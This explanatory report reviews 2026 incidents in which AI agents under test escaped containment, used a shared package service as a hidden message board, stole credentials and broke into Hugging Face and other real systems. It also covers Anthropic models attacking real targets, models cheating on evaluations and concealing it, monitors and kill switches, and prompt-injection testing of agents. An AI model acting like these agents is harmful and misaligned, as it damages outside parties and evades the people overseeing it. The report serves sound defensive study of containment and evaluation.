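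Without those safeguards, safety depended almost entirely on isolation. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal service that stored packages and could fetch new ones from outside.

Many training and test runs used the same service with the same credential. The credential let agents write to the service, so an agent could leave a file there for agents in other runs to read without breaking into anything. From May, agents used the service as a message board. They first asked each other for missing files, and later shared credentials and ways around the restrictions.

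The package service also gave the agents an indirect route to the internet. Network controls blocked direct connections from the agents, but the service was allowed to contact outside addresses, and flaws in it let the agents send requests through it. This made the service a confused deputy, because it used its own network access on behalf of agents that were supposed to have none.

The difficulty of the tasks gave the agents a reason to look for a way out of the test environment. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for the answer elsewhere, and guessed that Hugging Face might have it.

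### From the first alert to the discovery

OpenAI took 23 days after an alert about the test to discover that its agents had attacked another company. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with the one in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
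| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in on 5 July, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
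| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
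| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and informed Hugging Face |

The responders on 27 June already knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. Staff would expect a hacking test to set off security alerts, which may be why they let it continue. But the activity had spread beyond the systems the agents were supposed to attack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board's significance on 5 and 6 July.

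OpenAI fixed the known faults that week by blocking the flaw that had given agents administrator access, removing the shared credential from new runs and restricting what agents could request. But the package service could still contact the internet, and agents found another way through it within about a day of the restart. They also rebuilt the message board without the shared credential, which was possible because every run could still reach the same service.

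Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough either. Agents in other training and test runs had been using the first board since May, and OpenAI notes that the agents that created the second board had been in training while the first existed. A leak between environments can therefore affect what a model learns as well as what it can access.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Inside OpenAI, agents used stolen credentials on 19 July to read 956 entries in a secrets vault, including some belonging to the company's monitoring tool.

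Most of what is known about OpenAI's side of the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, and OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to independently review the models' behaviour. ITPro reported in November that California was suing OpenAI and that the state's attorney general had described the incident as one of 80 showing a loss of control.

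### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research containers. High-risk runs now use virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, and are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service. These changes fix the design, whereas the repair in early July fixed individual flaws.

The rule for handling alerts also changed. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had found a sufficient reason to stop it. Pausing by default makes sense for a test, since no customer is waiting for the result.

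OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool calls, then replayed the July activity to see what the new system would have caught. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what happened in July, so the replay doesn't show how well it would detect something new.

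On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in the network settings and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

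In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research runs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works.

1. A researcher links a planned run to an approved safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough.
2. Control Room gives the run an identifier.
3. Whenever the run needs output from a model, the software that operates the model checks with Control Room whether that identifier is still valid.
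4. To stop the run, a monitoring system or a person cancels the identifier. The model produces nothing more for that run after at most 35 seconds.
5. If Control Room itself fails, every run loses access to its model.

The stop works even if the run's own code is faulty or an agent has tampered with that code, much like blocking the shop's agent at the refund service. But Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done, and a program the agent started earlier might keep running unless somebody stops it too.

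OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a three-stage promotion process. Researchers first train and test a model in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the public gets access. The model must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI evaluates the safeguards along with the model at each stage, because the most important safeguards differ between stages.

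During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model behaves, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Training takes place without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's chat system and code, so strict isolation is no longer possible. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on checks that block dangerous actions. The review before staff use therefore has to establish that those checks work.

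OpenAI acknowledges that these controls slow down releases, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring during development adds 20% to computing costs.

### Anthropic's "offline" machines

Anthropic's test environment was already connected to the internet, so its models didn't need to break out. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the production systems of three organisations.

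The tests ran in environments built by a partner company, Irregular. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) clarifies that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not "escaped".

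In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

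Anthropic's first count was too low because its search had missed a set of runs, including a fourth incident from January. It found these runs in August while assembling records for METR. In its later assessment, Anthropic gives the total as four incidents in seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as serious. At the time of the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a review of a small sample would probably have found none of them.

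Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had reason to be wrong about where they were. In its later assessment it gave the models more of the blame. It restarted the recorded runs from various points with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, attacked much less often when given signs that it had no authorisation. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded the package, mostly carried on when the evidence of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous.

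Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as planned, so the open connection was the decisive fault. Once the machines were online, the outcome also depended on how each model interpreted what it saw. One research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to it, but says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Partners that test its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards must now commit to several practices.

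- They check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.
- They let the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for one outside it.
- They state what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid rule if the machine turns out to be online, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.
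- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end any run that leaves its scope.

A monitor shouldn't depend too heavily on the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have missed the package incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that blocks actions during the run reliably caught this behaviour.

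In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it access.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies, the NSA and CISA, set out ten voluntary ways of handling such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, gHale (2026) notes their emphasis on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

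The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The activity that triggered the alert of 27 June was probably already an incident by these definitions, because agents had taken over the package service the day before.

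Several of the practices address faults in OpenAI's set-up. The agencies recommend infrastructure that serves one run and is then discarded, and want agents to communicate only through intended channels. OpenAI's package service met neither recommendation, because every run could write to it. The agencies also recommend restarting only after verifying containment. According to National Law Review's summary, this includes testing the monitors and shutdown mechanisms, replaying the incident against the new controls, and recording the remaining risk. OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding the break-in, and agents were soon online again.

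A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect the organisations that agents break into. By his count, about half of roughly 30 incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent. This criticism is partly fair. The practices offer little to a company that discovers an unknown agent in its systems, although they tell developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. Notification can also come late. According to the same article, OpenAI informed Australia of a breach of a government website 84 days after it happened, and many companies delete their logs after 90 days.

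His other main complaint is that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but don't list identity systems, whose logs record which account or token did what. The Hugging Face incident supports him, because the 19 July alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what had happened was about unusual activity by the package service's identities.

The definition of a control incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, since an attacker instructed them. This suits a laboratory that wants to know whether a model misbehaves by itself, but it suits the shop less well, because hostile tickets are the most likely cause of a wrong refund and the response would be largely the same with or without an attacker.

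NIST already knew of some of these gaps. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop called for better control of agents' identities and credentials, and for contracts that require vendors to report incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its general incident guidance and to cover autonomous agents separately.

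### Should anyone test without safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that they must know what a model can do before deciding how to protect it. If a classifier blocks every hacking attempt, the test mostly measures the classifier. The developer also needs to know what the model could do if an attacker later got past the classifier. This is a good argument for companies that build powerful models, because they would otherwise release them without knowing what they can do.

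Testing justifies removing only the safeguards that interfere with the measurement. A test of hacking ability has to remove a classifier that refuses hacking tasks, but it can keep a monitor that lets the agent attack its assigned target and blocks attacks on anything else. When OpenAI ran its review model on records of the incident, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic now has a classifier that ends a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online.

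Keeping such a monitor also makes the test more accurate. ExploitGym is meant to measure whether a model can exploit a weakness itself, and an agent that steals the answer from Hugging Face has not shown that it can. The weak containment therefore made the results less reliable, in addition to harming another company's systems.

Testing a model without safeguards is reasonable if the test environment is more secure than production would need to be. The tests themselves raise the risk because the model has to attack computers persistently and inventively, and developers repeat the tests thousands of times. Organisations that can't provide several independent barriers, live monitoring and a reliable way to stop a test should leave this work to those that can.

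### What ordinary companies can learn

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees both cases as containment failures decided by long-established security basics. This fits Anthropic's case well, since closing the connection would have prevented the incidents. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents used previously unknown flaws. Even so, the agents had a shared service to exploit, and people saw warnings weeks before the attack.

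Few companies will test a model without its developer's classifiers, but many turn off their own checks, as the shop's programmer did with the check on tool calls. The shop may have good reason to measure how often the model obeys a hostile ticket when nothing stops it. It can do this with the refund rule still on, because the refund service logs each request before refusing it. To also see what the agent does after a successful refund, the team can replace the refund service with a stand-in that reports success, then delete the test environment afterwards.

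The shop should list every service that its test and production environments share, such as a package store, a build system or a log server, and check whether a test agent can write to each one and whether the service can contact the internet. At OpenAI, agents planted altered software in the package service, though the company found no evidence that any other run used it. If this happened at the shop, the altered package could end up on the live servers. A separate package store for testing, which agents can only read, would prevent this. The team would add new packages itself, so the store wouldn't need to fetch anything at an agent's request.

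Before each round of tests, someone should also try to reach an outside address from the test machine. This takes a minute and would have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It would have missed the problem at OpenAI, where direct connections failed as intended, so the shop also has to try the indirect routes through its shared services. If a contractor runs the tests, the shop should see the result of the check rather than rely on an assurance that the machines are offline.

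The shop can set a much lower threshold for stopping a test than for stopping the live agent, because stopping a test usually loses only some time, while stopping the live agent leaves customers waiting for refunds. It can decide in advance to stop the test at any sign that the test agent is outside its environment, and that whoever is on call may order the stop.

Any company can also be the target of another company's agents. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using user credentials that were already public, including 14 in a single dataset, and revoking those credentials would have removed one way in. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records because the records contained real attack commands. It used an open model on its own servers instead, and advises others to have one ready. A small shop would probably benefit more from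 keeping the logs of its identity and payment systems for a year, so that they still exist if a developer reports a break-in months later.

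## Do good test results show that an agent will be secure in production?

Suppose version 15 of the shop's support agent handles 300 hostile tickets in the test environment and obeys none of them. This result is evidence that the live agent is secure only if five conditions hold.

- Production runs the same model.
- The harness is the same, including the system prompt.
- The agent has the same permissions and tools.
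- Live tickets resemble the test tickets.
- The agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use.

The shop can keep the model, harness and permissions the same by deploying the exact version it tested. It has less control over the tickets, because attackers write some of them. It also can never be sure that the agent behaves the same way in production as it did in testing.

### The same model

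Two versions of a model can behave very differently in the same test. In November 2026, Anthropic published results for several Claude models from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

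A good result with Mythos 5.2 would therefore have been a poor predictor of Mythos 5's result, and the next version may not keep the improvement. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only about four scenarios in 1,800, which is too few to rank them.

These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often an agent will misuse a credential in production. Anthropic's scenarios gave the models a strong reason to escape, whereas the shop's agent can handle nearly every ticket with its three tools.

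### The same harness

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model tries to compromise systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared results under the lightweight, generic system prompts it uses to evaluate research models with results under a product's harness and system prompt. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise outside systems could be more than 100 times lower with the product's set-up.

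OpenAI's technical report calls this the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another. It gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and a fall from 50% to 0.5% would matter very differently from a fall from 1% to 0.01%. The harness and the prompt also changed together, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

Even so, the finding shows why a test result applies to the whole configuration tested and not to the model alone. A test with a bare research prompt may exaggerate the danger of the finished product, while a test of the product may make the model look safer than it will be in someone else's harness. The shop wrote its own harness and prompt, so it can't assume that OpenAI's hundredfold improvement applies to its agent.

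*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in August, compares harnesses more systematically. In each of its 128 cases, the agent's owner gives it an ordinary job in three messages, and something the agent handles during the job, such as a web page or a plug-in's description, contains a hostile instruction. The cases range from setting up the harness to recovering from an incident, and some involve payments and refunds, though all the services are simulated. Bai and colleagues ran every case three times on 14 combinations of model and harness. Another model judged each run on four points, shown here for the model GLM-5.2 in three harnesses.

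| Harness | Job completed | Attack succeeded | Attack left a lasting effect | Agent pointed out the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 95.3% | 54.7% | 18.0% | 92.2% |
| Hermes | 96.8% | 23.8% | 4.0% | 61.9% |
| Nanobot | 92.9% | 12.6% | 18.8% | 99.7% |

A team that checked only whether the agent completed its tasks would hardly notice a difference between the harnesses. Checking the agent's warnings isn't enough either, because it can warn of a risk and still carry out the attack. The figures imply that this happened in at least 47% of OpenClaw runs. The harness can also change which model looks safest. MiniMax M3 had the lowest attack rate on OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 had a lower rate on Nanobot.

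Which harness is safer can depend on the attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested attacks hidden in the set-up instructions of software projects, using the same model and project in two coding harnesses. Claude Code did better against one attack because it pauses before running a command, while Copilot CLI did better against another because its system prompt led the model to flag an untrusted web address.

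### The same permissions and tools

An agent may pass a test because something outside the model blocked its wrong actions. Suppose an earlier version of the shop's agent requested wrong refunds on 12 of the 300 hostile tickets, and the refund service refused all 12. The shop would have lost nothing, and the agent and the service together would deserve a good result. But if somebody later raised the refund limit in production, some similar requests could succeed. The team should record both how many wrong actions the agent attempted and how many succeeded.

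A test can miss a weakness completely if the test agent lacks a tool that the live agent has. For example, a test agent without an email tool can't leak customers' details by email, even if a ticket can easily manipulate it, so the test doesn't show whether a live agent with that tool would leak them. AWS traces "it worked in test" failures to settings that people change by hand in individual environments. Teams can find such differences by comparing the test and live configurations, as they do to detect drift.

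An agent's configuration also includes how much work it may do. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message board when they were allowed more reasoning, and some were allowed far more than OpenAI's products permit. A coding agent that behaves well in ten-minute tests may behave differently after being stuck on a problem all night.

### Similar inputs

Where a hostile instruction appears can affect whether an agent follows it. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), Sakib, Haque and colleagues tested 13 models in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They put identical text in either a tool's output or its description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible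 pairs of models, which model was more vulnerable depended on where the text appeared.

Most models were less sensitive than these two. For the median model, testing only tool outputs underestimated the higher of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points. The shop can't know which kind of model it has until it tests attacks in both tool outputs and tool descriptions. Hostile tickets reach its agent as tool output, but if it connects the courier's tracking server, attacks could also arrive in that company's tool descriptions. Defences need testing against both kinds of attack too, because repeating the user's instruction in the prompt worked well against attacks in tool outputs but left the agents much more exposed to those in descriptions.

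Attack success also depends on the task. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, but in 49.1% of runs on one security-related task. A published average is therefore a weak guide to the security of an agent that only handles refunds, and the shop should test its agent with tickets like those it receives.

Some attacks take effect long after the agent reads them. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 328 cases in which hostile content enters the agent's memory, a reusable skill or a shared file, and then influences a later, harmless request. When Zhang and colleagues removed any essential link in this chain, attack success fell from 25.8% to at most 2.5%. A test that ends after one session would miss most of these attacks. The shop's agent starts every ticket from the same approved notes, so single-ticket tests suit it better than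 they would suit an agent that keeps its own memory.

### Does the agent behave the same way when it matters?

Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in output from Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, than in output from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, so it also uses monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and research into what happens inside the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that AI models in general may behave differently during evaluation.

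An agent can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they might install. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

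Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. If the shop's agent pays a forbidden refund in a test, the team shouldn't dismiss the result just because the agent may have guessed that the money wasn't real. A refusal is weaker evidence that the agent is secure, because the same guess might explain it.

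The shop can make its test tickets more realistic to give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested, but the shop should still rely on the refund rule to stop wrong payments.

### Did the test measure the right thing?

Errors in the test software can also produce wrong results. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) found that 39 of the 43 hostile instructions in a prompt-injection benchmark had never reached the agent. The software recognised only four exact names for the places where it could insert an instruction. It silently skipped instructions meant for places with other names but still counted each as an attack trial.

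The benchmark also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent used it for legitimate work. By that standard, the shop's agent would have failed for refunding the broken mug, because an attacker also wants it to use the refund tool. When Shaw rescored the same recorded runs by what the agent had done with each tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. One small model had a reported rate of 62.8%, but in the corrected test it read the hostile text in 41 of the 43 attacks and followed none.

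These errors can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. The shop can avoid them by checking in its logs that each hostile ticket entered the agent's context and by scoring each refund by its order and amount.

Asking the agent what it did is a poor way to score a test. The UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers or working around network restrictions. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time when asked. The payment provider's test records are better evidence of whether the shop's agent issued a refund.

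### What no failures in 300 trials can show

Suppose the test is sound and the agent fails none of its trials. Let p be the true chance of failure on one trial and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, the bound is 0.00994, or about 1%. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. The table applies the bound to a larger company whose agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, assuming the trials were a random sample of those tasks.

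| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The agent may fail less often than the bound, or never, but 300 trials without a failure are not enough to rule out 100 failures a day.

The bound also covers only the kind of task that the team tested. The shop tested its agent on hostile tickets, so its 1% bound doesn't cover mistakes on ordinary ones. If five hostile tickets arrive each day, the agent might obey about one every 20 days.

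Repeating a ticket adds less evidence than writing a new one. If the shop wrote 30 hostile tickets and ran each ten times, it would have 300 results. But if the agent always responds to a given ticket in the same way, those results count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

Small tests are also bad at comparing defences. In Shaw's corrected test, one of the 43 attacks (2.3%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra without any added defence, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. Shaw calculates that detecting even a fall from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks on each version.

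The shop doesn't need to send its refund service 300 identical requests for 51 dollars, because the service, unlike the model, gives the same answer every time.

### Attackers who adapt

The statistical bound assumes that future tickets come from the same mix as the test tickets. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing tickets that are likely to work. Suppose each new hostile ticket has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who tries 100 different ones has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then send the successful ticket repeatedly. The success rate might rise from 1% to nearly 100% with no change to the agent.

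An attacker who knows how a defence works can also write attacks to get past it. Shaw cites research in which such attacks broke eight defences against prompt injection, with success rates above 50%. Shaw therefore doesn't treat a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks as proof that an agent is robust.

Software can do much of this adapting. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses two methods to automatically generate and improve attacks on agents with tools. It also cites a large competition in which attacks often didn't carry over between open models and the most advanced commercial ones. An attack developed on one model may therefore fail on the shop's model even if the shop isn't safe. Testers should develop attacks against the shop's own configuration and see the result of each attempt, as a patient attacker might.

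Testing an agent against attacks, however extensive, does not give a reliable failure rate for future attacks, because the next attacker may use a new method. It does show how much effort an attack takes and which protections still work after an attack has manipulated the model.

### A release in five stages

Each stage gives the agent more contact with real work and tests something that the earlier ones could not.

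1. **Tests for forbidden actions.** The team lists what the agent must never do, such as refunding an order that isn't attached to the ticket or contacting an unknown address. It first sends these requests directly with the agent's test credentials, and every one should fail. It then gives the agent tasks in which a forbidden action would be the easiest solution.
2. **Prompt-injection tests.** The team puts hostile text in tickets, order records and tool descriptions. A tester who knows the refund rule gets several days to improve the attacks. The team mixes in ordinary tickets, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
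3. **A run beside production.** The new version runs in shadow mode, with no power to act, and a person reviews the cases where it disagrees with the current version.
4. **Limited release.** The new version handles a small, random share of tickets, with a lower daily cap than usual.
5. **Continued checks.** After the full release, the team keeps testing whether the most important protections still work.

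The run beside production is the best check on whether the test tickets were realistic, but it can't show what the agent does after an action. No refund takes place, so the agent never sees a failed payment or a customer's reply. The limited release does show how the agent responds to these, but the agent will make some real mistakes.

A limited release takes time to produce enough data. If the shop gets 200 tickets a day and sends one in 20 to version 15, that version will take a month to handle 300. The shop should choose the tickets at random, because giving the new version only easy ones would make it look better than it is. AWS warns that teams often collect complaints and quality scores without connecting them to a particular version of the prompt or settings. If the shop records which version handled each ticket, it can tell whether a rise in complaints comes from version 15.

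Checks have to continue because production keeps changing. OpenAI points out that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap that none would have caused alone. It recommends that organisations keep trying to break their key protections with their own attacking agents. It is also adding automated probes and decoys to its research systems, so that an intruder is more likely to set off an alarm.

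The shop can do this on a small scale with the program that requests a 51-dollar refund each day. That program can also repeat the credential and network checks run before the release. The shop should get an alert if any forbidden request succeeds or if the program stops reporting. If the shop also uses an attacking agent, it should give that agent only test orders and tickets, because the agent may find a real gap and exploit it.

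After some changes, the agent should go through earlier stages again. A new model can alter any of the agent's behaviour, so the shop should start again from the tests for forbidden actions. If the shop adds a tool or rewrites the system prompt, it should run fresh prompt-injection tests, even if the change seems minor. If it only replaces an expiring payment key with another of the same scope, repeating the direct requests from the first stage is probably enough.
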